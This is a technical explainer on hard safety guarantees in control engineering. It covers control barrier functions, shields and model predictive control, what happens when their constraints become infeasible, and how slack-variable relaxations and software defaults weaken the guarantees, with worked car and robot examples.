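# What happens to hard safety guarantees when their constraints cannot be met

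## What a hard guarantee says and how its constraint becomes impossible to meet

A safety guarantee for a machine is a mathematical proof that the machine will never enter certain states, such as a car touching the one in front or a tank overflowing. Such proofs have become more important since engineers began to train controllers by machine learning, because a learned controller may perform very well without any proof about its behaviour. Engineers therefore often place a small module between the learned controller and the machine, simple enough to analyse, and prove the guarantee for that module. The proof then holds whatever the learned controller proposes, provided that at every moment at least one available action keeps the machine safe. When no such action exists, the module outputs either nothing or something that the proof does not cover.

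### Basic terms

A machine's *state*, x, is the list of quantities that determine what can happen next, such as position and speed. Its *action*, u, is whatever the controller can set at that moment, such as a braking force, a steering angle or a valve. A *hard constraint* is a condition that must hold at every moment and that the controller may not relax to improve performance. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with adaptive cruise control. Keeping a time gap of, for instance, 1.8 seconds to the car in front is a hard constraint, while reaching the chosen cruising speed is a soft one that the controller gives up whenever the two conflict.

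Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* that some states satisfy every constraint and yet lead to a violation that no action can prevent. Safety proofs therefore use sets of states. An *invariant set* is one that the controlled system never leaves once it starts inside. A set is *forward invariant* if this holds under one particular controller, and *control invariant* if some allowed action can always keep the state in the set. If an invariant set lies wholly within the constraints, a system that starts there is safe for all time. A *certificate* is a function or test result that establishes such a claim under stated assumptions.

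### A car that cannot stop in time

A car is driving straight at a wall. Its distance from the wall is d, its speed is v and its maximum braking deceleration is a. Under full braking, it travels v²/(2a) metres before stopping. With a = 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, 40 m from 20 m/s and 90 m from 30 m/s.

The hard constraint is that the car must not hit the wall, or d ≥ 0, where d is the distance to the wall. Suppose the car is 30 m away and moving at 20 m/s. The constraint holds, but even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, the car reaches the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. A monitor that checks only d ≥ 0 detects no violation during those two seconds. The set of states with d ≥ 0 is therefore not invariant. The largest invariant set inside it consists of the states with d ≥ v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed and a is its maximum braking deceleration.

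The tutorial *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, March 2026) derives the same bound and adds a deliberately absurd case, in which a vehicle is already at the wall and moving into it at the speed of light. The vehicle satisfies d ≥ 0 only at the starting instant. Stronger brakes would not guarantee that a vehicle starting in the set d ≥ 0 stays there, because brakes affect position only by changing speed. *On the Degree of Safety* (Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt, 2026) measures this problem with the invariance authority demand, which is the control force needed to keep a machine from crossing the boundary of a set, divided by the force available. The machine can stay in the set if the value is 1 or less, but for the set d ≥ 0 the value is infinite.

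In other systems the demand is finite. In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) study a one-variable system in which x changes at the rate x³ + u, where u must lie between −0.5 and 0.75 and x is supposed to stay between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the system drifts outward at rate 1 and the controller can push back with only 0.5, so the demand is 2, and doubling the actuator's limits would make the whole interval safe. With the existing limits, the controller can keep x within bounds only if it starts between roughly −0.91 and 0.79. Gacsi and colleagues therefore call the interval the user specifies a "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for one that the controller can keep x inside.

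### The devices that enforce a constraint

A *safety filter* is a module that changes a proposed action as little as possible so that a safety condition holds. The most common kind uses a *control barrier function* (CBF). This is a safety margin h, with h ≥ 0 in the safe set, for which some allowed action always satisfies

ḣ ≥ −γh,

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ sets how fast the margin may shrink. (The general theory allows any suitable increasing function of h in place of γh.) The inequality lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets small: h can fall no faster than the exponential curve e^(−γt), with t for time, and so it never drops below zero. For many machines the inequality is linear in the action. Finding the allowed action closest to the proposed one is then a *quadratic program* (QP), a problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints that a computer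 can solve quickly. Ames and colleagues cite controllers of this type running between 200 and 1,000 times a second.

For the car, a suitable margin is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance left after stopping under full braking. If u is now the deceleration, the margin changes at the rate −v + vu/a. Full braking makes this rate zero, so an allowed action exists wherever h ≥ 0. Solving the inequality for u gives the braking the filter requires, u ≥ a(1 − γh/v). With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the filter requires no braking at 60 m, half the available braking at 50 m, and all of it at 40 m.

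Where the choices are discrete, the corresponding device is a *shield*, a filter that blocks or replaces disallowed actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one by solving a game. The environment picks what happens next from everything that a simplified model allows, and the system picks its action. The solution is a winning region, the set of all states from which the system can avoid unsafe states for ever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in this region. In their example, a 100-litre tank has an inflow valve that admits up to 2 litres a second and cannot be switched again for three seconds after each switch. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, so it acts before any overflow occurs.

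Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, so such a shield always has an action to allow. But if the real environment does something the model excludes, the rules of the game count that as a win for the system, so the proof does not cover anything that happens afterwards.

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans over a short horizon, carries out the first action of the plan, and then plans again. The constraints apply to the whole plan, but if the horizon is too short, a plan can meet them even when a later violation is already unavoidable. If the car at 20 m/s plans one second ahead, with no condition on where the plan must end, it keeps finding acceptable plans until it is 17.5 m from the wall, though it had to start braking by 40 m to stop in time.

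The usual solution is to require each plan to end in a terminal set, a small invariant set within the constraints. This yields *recursive feasibility*: if a safe action exists now, one will still exist at every later step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves this by taking the last plan, deleting the action just executed, shifting the rest forward, and appending one action that keeps the state in the terminal set. The result satisfies every constraint, so the new planning problem has at least one solution. The proof assumes an exact model, fixed constraints, and a terminal set that really is invariant. For nonlinear systems, such sets are extremely hard to compute, according to *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023). A long enough horizon would also ensure recursive feasibility,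 but in general nobody knows how long is enough. A third option is to make every plan end at rest, which is simple but can be very restrictive. With a one-second horizon, the car could then never drive faster than 5 m/s.

### Candidate and valid barrier functions

The car's margin worked because it included the stopping distance. Designers often set h to the distance to the obstacle instead. Kim calls such a function a *candidate CBF*, meaning a margin function used as a CBF before anyone has shown that an action satisfying the inequality always exists. It becomes a *valid* CBF only once someone has shown this for every state in the claimed safe set, under the machine's true limits.

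In the car example, the candidate h = d gives an inequality that does not include the brakes, since the distance changes at the rate −v whatever the brakes are doing. The standard remedy, a "high-order" CBF, applies the rate condition twice. It first requires γd − v ≥ 0, and then requires this quantity to shrink at a rate no greater than γ times its value. The result is u ≥ 2γv − γ²d. The table compares the braking that the two margins require at 20 m/s, with γ = 1 and brakes that can deliver 5 m/s².

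| Distance from wall | Braking required with h = d | Braking required with h = d − v²/(2a) | Result of full braking from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | none | none | stops 20 m short |
| 50 m | none | 2.5 m/s² | stops 10 m short |
| 40 m | none | 5 m/s² | stops at the wall |
| 35 m | 5 m/s² | outside the safe set | hits at 7 m/s |
| 30 m | 10 m/s² (infeasible) | outside the safe set | hits at 10 m/s |

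A constraint or an optimization problem is *infeasible* when no available action satisfies it in the current state. The filter with the geometric margin requires no braking at 40 m, the last point at which full braking would prevent the crash. It becomes infeasible only below 35 m, about 5 m after the crash has become unavoidable.

Raising γ to 2 makes the QP feasible again, because the same filter then requires no braking at 30 m, but the car still crashes. In a similar system, Lin and colleagues doubled the rate from 4 to 8 when the QP first became infeasible. This restored feasibility for a while, but the trajectory still left the permitted area. Lowering γ works better. For speeds up to a/γ, the required braking never exceeds a, so with γ = 0.25 and a top speed of 20 m/s, the geometric margin is a valid CBF. However, the car must then stay at least 80 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which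 is twice its stopping distance. Kim describes this trade-off in general terms and recommends claiming safety only for a restricted range of speeds.

But γ can also be too low. Lin and colleagues give an example in which a machine can easily stay in its safe set, but the QP becomes infeasible because γ is too small, and doubling γ fixes the problem. They call this representational infeasibility, because the fault lies in the chosen h or γ. Infeasibility is intrinsic when the set itself contains states from which the machine cannot recover. No choice of h or γ helps then, and either the set must shrink or the actuators must improve. An infeasible QP therefore does not by itself mean that the machine is about to leave the safe set. In Lin and colleagues' example, the state stayed inside throughout the infeasible period. The car with γ = 2 shows that a feasible QP does not mean the machine is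 safe, either.

### How safe actions run out

A constraint can become infeasible for several reasons, which often occur together:

- The actuators are too weak to produce the action that the constraint requires.
- Two constraints conflict, so that each leaves some actions open but no action satisfies both.
- A disturbance or an error in the model carries the machine to a state that the designer had ruled out.
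- The controller acts in discrete time steps, and the state leaves the safe set between two of them.
- A learned certificate is wrong about some states and classes them as recoverable when they are not.

Actuator limits were a problem for the method from early on. The first barrier that Ames and colleagues propose for cruise control is the distance to the car in front minus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.8 seconds. This barrier is valid if the wheels can deliver unlimited force. With brakes limited to 5 m/s², as in the example above, full braking reduces the required gap by 9 m each second. A car with exactly the required gap can therefore maintain it only while closing on the car in front at 9 m/s or less. In their simulation, the controlled car has a target speed of 22 m/s and meets another doing 10 m/s, a difference of 12 m/s. Ames and colleagues recognized the problem and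 built a second barrier that accounts for the force limits. They left open how to design barriers under bounded inputs for systems like the car and the wall, where the action affects the margin only through the speed.

A filter that solves one QP per step can also make its own constraint impossible to meet. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2020) calls this approach myopic. The best action for the current step may lead to a state where the barrier inequality requires more braking than the car has, so the next QP has no solution. The paper adds a "feasibility constraint" that keeps the machine away from such states and never conflicts with the existing constraints. This constraint has to be worked out for each kind of problem.

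Constraints can conflict when a car brakes on a road with ice on one side. Braking each wheel as hard as its grip allows gives the shortest stop but can spin the car, while braking both sides equally prevents the spin but lengthens the stop. Gacsi and colleagues designed their controller for this case. In general, each requirement allows a set of actions, and *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that the QP is infeasible when the sets for a safety and a stability requirement do not intersect. Checking each barrier separately is therefore not enough, and a designer also needs to show that some action satisfies all of them at once. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that such an action exists at every state for one family of constraints.

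A constraint can be impossible to meet even when it is the only one and the available force is unlimited. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) covers linear systems that must stay outside an ellipsoid. At certain states the action has no immediate effect on the margin, so if the system's drift toward the ellipsoid violates the inequality there, no action can satisfy it. Raising γ does not help in this case, because the constraint is feasible throughout the set either for every positive γ or for none.

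Disturbances and model errors can make the numbers in the certificate wrong. If a wet road cuts the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 40 to 50 m, so a gap between those distances is no longer long enough to stop in. Robust barrier functions allow for this by requiring extra margin in proportion to the worst disturbance. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) describes versions that assume known bounds on the disturbance and on the error in estimating the state. Setting these bounds cautiously high makes the inequality harder to satisfy, but the proof no longer applies if the actual disturbance or error exceeds them.

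The theory behind most CBF filters also assumes that the computer solves the QP continuously. Real filters solve it at intervals, and Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) stress in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...* that each solution certifies safety only at the instant it is calculated. With γ = 20, the car's valid margin permits coasting at 41 m and 20 m/s, but a tenth of a second later the car is at 39 m and can no longer stop in time. Brunke and colleagues found a subtler failure in a simulated quadrotor model with a step of one millisecond. At states where the action had no immediate effect on the margin, the filter became inactive and let any command through. The commands then began to swing between −3.2 and 2.0, although the unfiltered controller's command was a constant −0.1, and the system left its safe set.

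Learned certificates are used because invariant sets are hard to compute, but they introduce their own error. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) ends its plans in an approximate set and states that this set may not be invariant. The shift-and-append proof then fails at its last step, because the action to append may not exist.

### When the guarantee restates its assumption

Kim's tutorial turns these difficulties into an argument about what published guarantees are worth. It has four steps.

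1. The central theorem about CBFs is correct: if h is a CBF, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the safe set.
2. The words "h is a CBF" already contain the claim that a suitable action exists, within the machine's limits, at every state in that set.
3. Many papers choose h from geometry and invoke the theorem without checking this claim.
4. What such papers have shown is that the system is safe if an action that keeps it safe always exists, which is their assumption in other words.

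Kim illustrates the pattern with an intentionally empty theorem. It assumes a controller that keeps the system in a set and concludes that the system stays in the set, so the vehicle hitting the wall at the speed of light is "safe" under that assumption.

The theorem in the first step is not circular. It replaces a question about the whole future with an inequality that can be checked state by state, which Kim acknowledges is a real gain. The argument becomes circular when nobody checks the inequality. The third step is the one open to dispute, because it is a claim about a literature and Kim offers a typical flawed argument but no count of papers. Lin and colleagues endorse the warning, and *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* independently observes that most methods which add input limits use slack to make the QP solvable and "lack guarantees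 of safety/stability". On the other side, Xiao and colleagues and Gacsi and colleagues do the work that Kim asks for. Some papers also state the limitation openly, such as *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026), which says that it treats the case of unconstrained input. Its result is a *conditional guarantee*, one that holds only while named conditions hold, and it is not circular. An engineer with real motors must still check the condition before using the result.

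Many robots can satisfy any number of these constraints at once by standing still, if the obstacles are fixed. These robots are *driftless* systems, meaning that they don't move when they receive no command. Mobile robots are driftless if one models them as obeying velocity commands directly, and so are robot arms whose inner control loop tracks commanded joint speeds. The zero command leaves every margin h unchanged, so it satisfies ḣ ≥ −γh wherever h ≥ 0. Every candidate CBF is therefore valid without further checking, provided that the zero command is allowed.

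The objection is right for driftless models, and Kim proves it as a theorem. But Kim also concludes that if standing still is enough for safety, success on such a robot is little evidence for the method. In Kim's simulations, a crude geometric rule prevented collisions on driftless models just as well as a barrier filter did. Kim describes a flawed argument that proves a theorem for general systems, uses the distance to an obstacle as the margin, and then tests only on a driftless model. That test cannot reveal the failure shown by the car in the table.

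Even driftless robots lose the exemption when obstacles move, because the margin then changes while the robot stands still. Suppose a robot can move at 1 m/s and a pedestrian walks straight at it at 1.5 m/s. The distance between them falls by at least half a metre every second, and once the margin reaches zero no command satisfies the inequality. Safety now depends on an assumption about how fast people walk. The driftless model also holds only to the extent that the inner loop makes a heavy arm behave as if it had no inertia. The objection therefore applies to slow machines among fixed obstacles, but not to cars, drones or robots in crowds.

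### Responses to infeasibility

When no action satisfies the constraint, the simplest response is to stop and return no answer. A bare QP does this by default, which leaves the machine without a controller. A designer can instead add a *slack variable*, δ, which measures how far the constraint may be broken, and penalise larger values of it. The problem then always has a solution, though not necessarily a safe one. The system can also switch to a *fallback mode*, a behaviour such as braking to a halt that it uses only when its normal controller has no acceptable action. Some designs loosen the threshold by letting the margin shrink faster or by accepting a small probability of harm. Others penalise unsafe behaviour from the start, or require only that its average stay below a limit. Infeasibility of the kind in the table then does not arise, because no individual action is forbidden. Kim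 calls the resulting systems "safety-informed" at best.

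## Slack variables in safety filters

Adding slack to a safety filter can invalidate its safety proof, depending on which constraint the slack loosens and on the form of the penalty. With the most common penalty, the machine can leave the safe set even when a safe action exists at every moment.

### The relaxed quadratic program

A relaxed filter chooses the action u and the slack δ together:

minimise |u − u₀|² + λδ²

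subject to ḣ ≥ −γh − δ, with δ ≥ 0 and u within the actuator limits.

The term |u − u₀|² penalizes changes to the controller's command, u₀. The slack δ is the amount by which the margin may shrink faster than the original rule allows, and λδ² penalizes this slack. A large enough δ satisfies the inequality in any state, so the problem always has a solution.

The car that uses its distance from the wall as its margin is 30 m away and moving at 20 m/s. The strict filter's QP had no solution because it required 10 m/s² from brakes that deliver 5. With any λ of at least 1, the relaxed filter returns full braking and δ = 5. The car still hits the wall at 10 m/s, but a filter that stopped with an error message might have left it coasting at 20. This is the best case for slack, because nothing could have prevented the crash and the relaxed problem still produced the most useful action available.

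*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) adds slack because actuator limits can make the strict problem infeasible. It treats the penalty weight as a setting to tune, where a small weight favours performance and a large one makes the filter more cautious. The weight therefore also affects the car's behaviour in ordinary driving, when a safe action exists.

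### Slack on the goal

Many controllers put a performance goal into the same QP, usually through a control Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the goal that some action can always reduce. Because the goal and the barrier may conflict, a designer can put slack on the goal alone. In the cruise-control QP of Ames and colleagues, only the target speed has slack.

Slack on the goal constraint leaves the safety theorem intact, because the proof that the car stays in the safe set uses only the barrier inequality, which doesn't contain that slack. The designer loses the guarantee of reaching the goal. In general, no penalty on the slack, however large, restores that guarantee, and a robot may come to rest behind an obstacle with its target on the other side.

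Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, apply the same separation to a learned component. An ordinary filter makes the smallest correction it can at each step, but many small corrections can add up to more than a single early correction. They train a neural network to estimate the total correction still to come from any state, and they require each action to keep that total near its estimated minimum. Because the network may be wrong, they allow slack in this requirement but not in the barrier condition.

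The new filter has a solution exactly when the ordinary CBF filter has one. If an allowed action exists everywhere in the safe set, the machine stays in that set however bad the network's estimates are. The slack appears only in the performance bound, where each unit of slack raises the guaranteed maximum total correction by one unit. In a simulated quadrotor task with two spherical obstacles, the filter roughly halved the average total correction over 100 starting states not used in training. A bad network could have eliminated that reduction, but it could not have caused a collision in the model.

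### A robot pushed toward a wall

Slack on the barrier constraint itself, by contrast, can let the machine cross the safety boundary. At the boundary, where the margin h is 0, the strict constraint requires ḣ ≥ 0, so h cannot fall below 0. Adding slack δ > 0 relaxes this to ḣ ≥ −δ, which allows h to become negative.

A one-dimensional example can test whether the solver uses slack only when the strict problem is infeasible. A robot's velocity can be set directly, so ḣ = u, where h is its distance from a wall and u is its velocity away from the wall. Its controller keeps commanding u₀ = −v, straight at the wall. The strict filter requires u ≥ −γh, so it starts to slow the robot at a distance of v/γ, and the robot then approaches the wall ever more slowly without crossing it. Standing still is always allowed, so the strict problem is always feasible and slack is never necessary.

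Now add slack with the quadratic penalty. Once the filter intervenes, u = −γh − δ, and the cost to minimise is

(v − γh − δ)² + λδ².

Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = (v − γh)/(1 + λ). At the wall this equals v/(1 + λ), which is the speed at which the robot crosses. The robot comes to rest where u = 0, which means δ = −γh, and substituting this into the formula for δ gives

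h = −v/(γλ).

With v = 1 m/s, γ = 1 per second and λ = 10, the robot reaches the line of the wall at 9 cm/s and, if no solid wall blocks it, stops 10 cm beyond. Raising λ to 1,000 cuts the distance to 1 mm, but no finite λ makes it zero. The quadratic penalty λδ² has zero slope at δ = 0, so the first small amount of slack adds almost no penalty, but it reduces the correction by a definite amount. The optimum therefore includes some slack whenever the filter intervenes.

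A linear penalty ρδ, by contrast, grows at the rate ρ even when δ is near zero. The objective is now (v − γh − δ)² + ρδ, which changes at the rate ρ − 2(v − γh) as δ increases from zero. If ρ ≥ 2v, this rate is never negative on the safe side of the wall, so the best δ is zero and the robot stops at the wall, as it would under the strict filter.

If ρ is smaller than 2v, the outcome is worse than with a quadratic penalty. Close to the wall, the solution is u = −(v − ρ/2), a speed that doesn't depend on h. The robot passes the wall at that speed and never stops. The table compares the penalties for two approach speeds, with γ = 1 per second.

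| Filter | Controller commands 1 m/s | Controller commands 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | stops at the wall | stops at the wall |
| Quadratic, λ = 10 | stops 10 cm beyond | stops 20 cm beyond |
| Linear, ρ = 2 | stops at the wall | passes the wall at 1 m/s and keeps going |
| Both, λ = 10 and ρ = 2 | stops at the wall | stops 10 cm beyond |

The last row is a sensible compromise. The linear term removes slack in ordinary conditions, and the quadratic term limits how large the slack grows when the linear weight is too small.

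### When a penalty is exact

An *exact penalty* is one under which the solver breaks a constraint only when no action can satisfy it. Whether a penalty is exact depends on the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the minimum objective value would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. In the wall example, the multiplier is 2(v − γh). A linear penalty is exact in a given state if its weight ρ is at least as large as the multiplier in that state. If there are several constraints, each with its own slack variable, each weight must be at least as large as its constraint's multiplier. If the constraints share one slack variable, its weight must be at least the sum of their multipliers. A purely quadratic penalty is not exact in any state where the multiplier is positive.

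In *Deep FlexQP*, Oshin, Ghosh and colleagues build a general-purpose solver on a linear penalty. The solver recovers the original optimum when the original constraints are feasible, and otherwise minimises the violation while breaking as few constraints as possible. This matters for safety filters because a linear penalty tends to concentrate the violation. For example, a robot boxed in by five people may keep its full distance from four of them and let the whole violation fall on the fifth.

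Exactness is difficult because the multiplier changes from state to state while ρ usually stays fixed. With a single barrier and no binding actuator limit, the multiplier is twice the size of the correction, divided by the action's effect on the margin (how much ḣ changes per unit of u). It is large when the controller proposes an action far from safe, as an untested neural network may do, and it grows without limit as the machine approaches a state where its action has no effect on the margin. Actuator limits can raise it further by ruling out the most effective corrections.

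For example, suppose the car starts 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, with the valid margin h = d − v²/(2a) and a = 5 m/s², so that h is exactly zero. The controller commands coasting, but the strict filter brakes fully until the car stops at the wall. One unit of braking changes ḣ by v/a, so the multiplier is 2 × 5 ÷ (v/5), or 50/v. At 20 m/s this is only 2.5, so a weight of ρ = 10 appears more than large enough.

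But the multiplier reaches 10 when the car has slowed to 5 m/s, 2.5 m from the wall. Below that speed, the optimum uses slack in place of some braking. The relaxed filter brakes at 4 m/s² when the car is moving at 4 m/s, 3 m/s² at 3 m/s, and so on, and the car reaches the wall at 2.5 m/s. With ρ = 1,000 it arrives at 2.5 cm/s, which would hardly matter for a car but still contradicts the theorem. Since 50/v grows without limit as the car slows, no fixed ρ stays exact until the car stops.

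A simple fix here is to divide the barrier inequality by v/a before adding the slack, which gives u ≥ a(1 − γh/v) − δ. This has the same solutions when δ = 0, but its multiplier is 10 at every speed, so ρ = 10 is enough. Whether a given weight is exact therefore depends partly on how the designer writes the constraint. To claim exactness, the designer has to bound the multiplier over the whole safe set, which requires much of the same analysis as proving that the strict filter is feasible.

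### Letting the shrink rate vary

An *optimal-decay filter* loosens the inequality in another place. It makes the shrink rate adjustable by a factor ω, normally 1, and solves

minimise |u − u₀|² + λ(ω − 1)²

subject to ḣ ≥ −ωγh, with ω ≥ 0.

Whenever h is above zero, a large enough ω permits any rate of shrinking, so the QP always has a solution inside the safe set. At the boundary, ωγh is zero whatever ω is, and the inequality reads ḣ ≥ 0 again. Unlike ordinary slack, this relaxation disappears exactly where the safety proof needs it to. (The restriction ω ≥ 0 matters outside the safe set, where a negative ω would permit the machine to go further out.)

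In the wall example, the best factor is ω = (λ + γhv)/(λ + γ²h²). With λ = 10 and the other numbers as before, ω never exceeds 1.03 and returns to 1 at the wall. The robot stops where the strict filter would stop it, even though the penalty is quadratic.

In general, the safety guarantee requires ω to stay below some fixed ceiling. If it does, the machine satisfies a strict barrier with γ multiplied by that ceiling, and the usual proof applies. The optimal-decay filter therefore works well for what Lin and colleagues call representational infeasibility, in which a safe action exists but the chosen γ is too small to allow it.

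The variable ω does not help a machine that has no safe action. The robot in the earlier example can retreat at only 1 m/s from a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. Even at full speed, the gap closes by half a metre per second, so with γ = 1 the filter needs ω = 1 at half a metre, 5 at 10 cm and 50 at 1 cm. Because ω has no upper limit, the QP has a solution at every moment before contact, but the robot and pedestrian still collide one second after the gap is half a metre. Capping ω restores the safety proof for as long as the QP has a solution, but the QP may then become infeasible again.

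Computers also hold each action until the next calculation, which limits how large ωγ can safely be. If the filter runs every 0.1 s and ωγ exceeds 10 per second, a robot moving at the maximum permitted speed crosses the boundary before the filter runs again.

### Software defaults and published practice

Engineers who use a ready-made toolbox may have slack on the barrier without choosing it. CBFpy is an open-source Python package that builds CBF filters from a user's equations of motion and margin function. According to its documentation page *CBF Config*, relaxation is on by default, with a penalty weight of 1,000 on each barrier. If the user supplies actuator limits, these become soft too, with a weight of 100,000. The developers write that with relaxation "safety is not guaranteed", and that anyone who wants strict enforcement must handle infeasible problems in a higher-level controller.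 They explain that the default supports machine learning, since training a controller through its filter requires derivatives of the filter's output, which CBFpy can supply only for the relaxed problem.

CBFpy's solver uses a linear penalty, so the relaxation can be exact. In its quick-start example, a force pushes a one-kilogram robot along a line, and the filter must keep the robot beyond a certain point. The example leaves relaxation at its default and sets no limit on the force, so a safe force always exists. With a weight of 1,000, the filter uses no slack unless it must correct the proposed force by more than 500 newtons. The guarantee is sound in this example, apart from the effects of discrete time steps and solver accuracy, but it depends on the unlimited force, so a user who adds real motor limits may lose it.

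If an actuator limit has slack, the QP may return a command that the motor cannot deliver, and the barrier inequality then holds in the solver but not in the machine. The hundredfold difference between the two weights makes this unlikely. However, the source code of a different version of CBFpy applies a single weight to barriers and actuator limits. Suppose the car with the valid margin is 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s, already too close to stop. Satisfying the inequality would take 6.25 m/s² of braking. At this speed, one unit of braking changes ḣ by 4 units, so with equal weights, exceeding the brake limit incurs a smaller penalty than violating the barrier. The QP therefore returns 6.25 m/s² with no slack on the barrier, but the brakes deliver only 5 m/s².

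CBFpy can also relax a goal and a barrier together. Its *CLF-CBF Config* has default weights of 100 for the goal and 10,000 for the barrier, with a warning that "tuning the relaxation parameters is critical". The tuning matters because the solver weighs one violation against the other. When the target is farther away, the robot falls further short of its goal condition, so the solver may allow more slack on the barrier even if the robot is at the same distance from the same obstacle.

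In JuliaHub's *Safety Filters and Control Barrier Functions*, the safety constraint is soft by default and the actuator limits are hard, so a command never exceeds what the machine can do. The page describes such filters as providing "formal safety guarantees", but that is true only of the strict version. The filters return a status code with each action, and in the page's worked example a code of 2 means that the solver had to soften a constraint. MathWorks also uses the phrase "formal safety guarantees" in *Enforce Safety Constraints with Control Barrier Functions*, for a QP with a strict barrier and strict action bounds. The phrase matches the theorem if the barrier and bounds never conflict, but the page doesn't explain what the filter outputs when they do.

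In *V-OCBF*, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on recorded data alone to serve as the barrier. Actuator limits can make the resulting QP infeasible, so they add a slack variable δ with the penalty λδ² as a standard remedy. They report that δ "remains close to zero throughout our experiments" and attribute this to the training, which already takes the actuator limits into account, so the filter's constraint is seldom impossible to meet.

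Kurtz and Davydov (2026), in *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows*, study generative models that turn random noise into a robot's path in many small steps. One of the methods they compare against applies a CBF filter at each step. The strict QP became infeasible at some point in every task they tried it on, so they relaxed it with slack variables. They write that the need for relaxation indicates that "we do not have a true control barrier function", and they report that some generated paths hit obstacles.

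Their inference is right about states inside the safe set, since a valid CBF has an allowed action at each of them, but it needs some care in two other cases. A path that starts as random noise may begin inside an obstacle, where the definition used here gives no guarantee, and several barriers that are each valid alone can still conflict. Slack is also weaker evidence than infeasibility, because a quadratic penalty produces slack even when the barrier is valid and the strict problem is feasible, as the wall example showed.

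### The argument from near-zero slack

Reports such as that of Tayal and colleagues invite an argument that goes further than they do:

1. In the test runs, the recorded slack stayed near zero.
2. The machine therefore obeyed the barrier inequality in those runs.
3. A machine that starts in the safe set and obeys the inequality never leaves it.
4. The guarantee therefore held in the runs, and it will hold in use.

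The record of slack values needs checking first. The CBFpy code described above returns only the action, so a user has to change the code to see the slack. Averaging the slack over a run can hide a short peak at the one dangerous moment. If actuator limits are also soft, the slack on the barrier can be zero even when the machine fails to carry out the command.

Whether slack is "near zero" also depends on γ. Slack is a rate, and if a slack of δ persists, the margin can settle as low as −δ/γ. With γ = 0.1 per second, a steady slack of 1 cm/s is enough to put the robot 10 cm past the wall. Bounding the slack therefore bounds the violation, but this is a weaker guarantee than the original. Solver accuracy also limits how small a slack the record can show. CBFpy's default tolerance is 0.001. Chang and colleagues point out that a solver running 20 to 50 times a second may stop before it converges,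 and that it often returns the same "infeasible" status when this happens as it does for a problem with no solution.

Slack shows whether a machine obeys the constraint only if the solver's model of the machine is correct, because the solver uses that model to calculate ḣ. Tayal and colleagues tested a filter on a vehicle that had to steer around a circular obstacle at constant speed. When the QP used equations of motion that a neural network had learned from data, 98.28% of episodes were safe. With the true equations, the same filter kept 99.52% safe. Unsafe episodes thus fell from 1.72% to 0.48%, which suggests that errors in the learned model caused most of them. Slack cannot reveal such errors, because the solver checks the inequality against the model and not the real machine. The remaining failures may come from the learned barrier or from starting positions where a collision was already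 unavoidable. Tayal and colleagues state that their barrier is not a formally verified certificate and that its guarantees "remain empirical".

The theorem in the third step is sound, but it requires the inequality to hold exactly at the boundary, and it is not useful if h = 0 marks the wrong boundary. For example, if the car with the distance margin coasts at 20 m/s to 40 m from the wall, its filter (with γ = 1) uses no slack until the car is 33 m from the wall, when it needs 36 m to stop.

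Low slack in testing does not guarantee low slack in later use, because slack is zero in every state where the filter has nothing to correct. Runs that stay far from the boundary therefore give no evidence about the states where the filter must intervene. A new controller, a heavier load or a more crowded room may take the machine to states that were not tested, and a policy trained through a relaxed filter may learn to rely on slack. A small number of runs can mislead even if they approach the boundary. Kurtz and Davydov report an average violation of zero for their relaxed CBF filter over 20 samples in each obstacle task, excluding samples that ended in numerical errors, but they also report collisions with the same method.

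The slack δ is available at every time step, so the machine can monitor it during operation and an engineer doesn't have to rely on old test runs. If the model is accurate enough and the machine started in the safe set, it remains there for as long as δ is exactly zero. This guarantee doesn't require a proof that h is a valid CBF. Monitoring is more useful with a linear penalty, because with a large enough weight a positive δ means that no allowed action satisfies the inequality, whereas under a quadratic penalty δ is positive every time the filter intervenes.

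The monitor's usefulness depends on what the machine can still do when δ becomes positive. That may be early enough for a robot that can stand still among fixed obstacles. But when δ first becomes positive for the car with the distance margin, the car already has 3 m less room than it needs to stop.

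## Relaxations that keep a weaker guarantee

A filter that uses slack loses its original guarantee but may still have a weaker one. If a designer can prove a limit on the slack, the machine stays in a set somewhat larger than the safe set, and a short calculation gives that set's size. Other designs provably return the machine to the safe set after it leaves, or give up the least important constraint first. These guarantees are weaker but still proven, and they are useful if they rule out the harm that the constraint was meant to prevent.

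### How far slack can take the machine

Suppose the slack δ never exceeds some number D. The relaxed constraint then gives

ḣ ≥ −γh − D.

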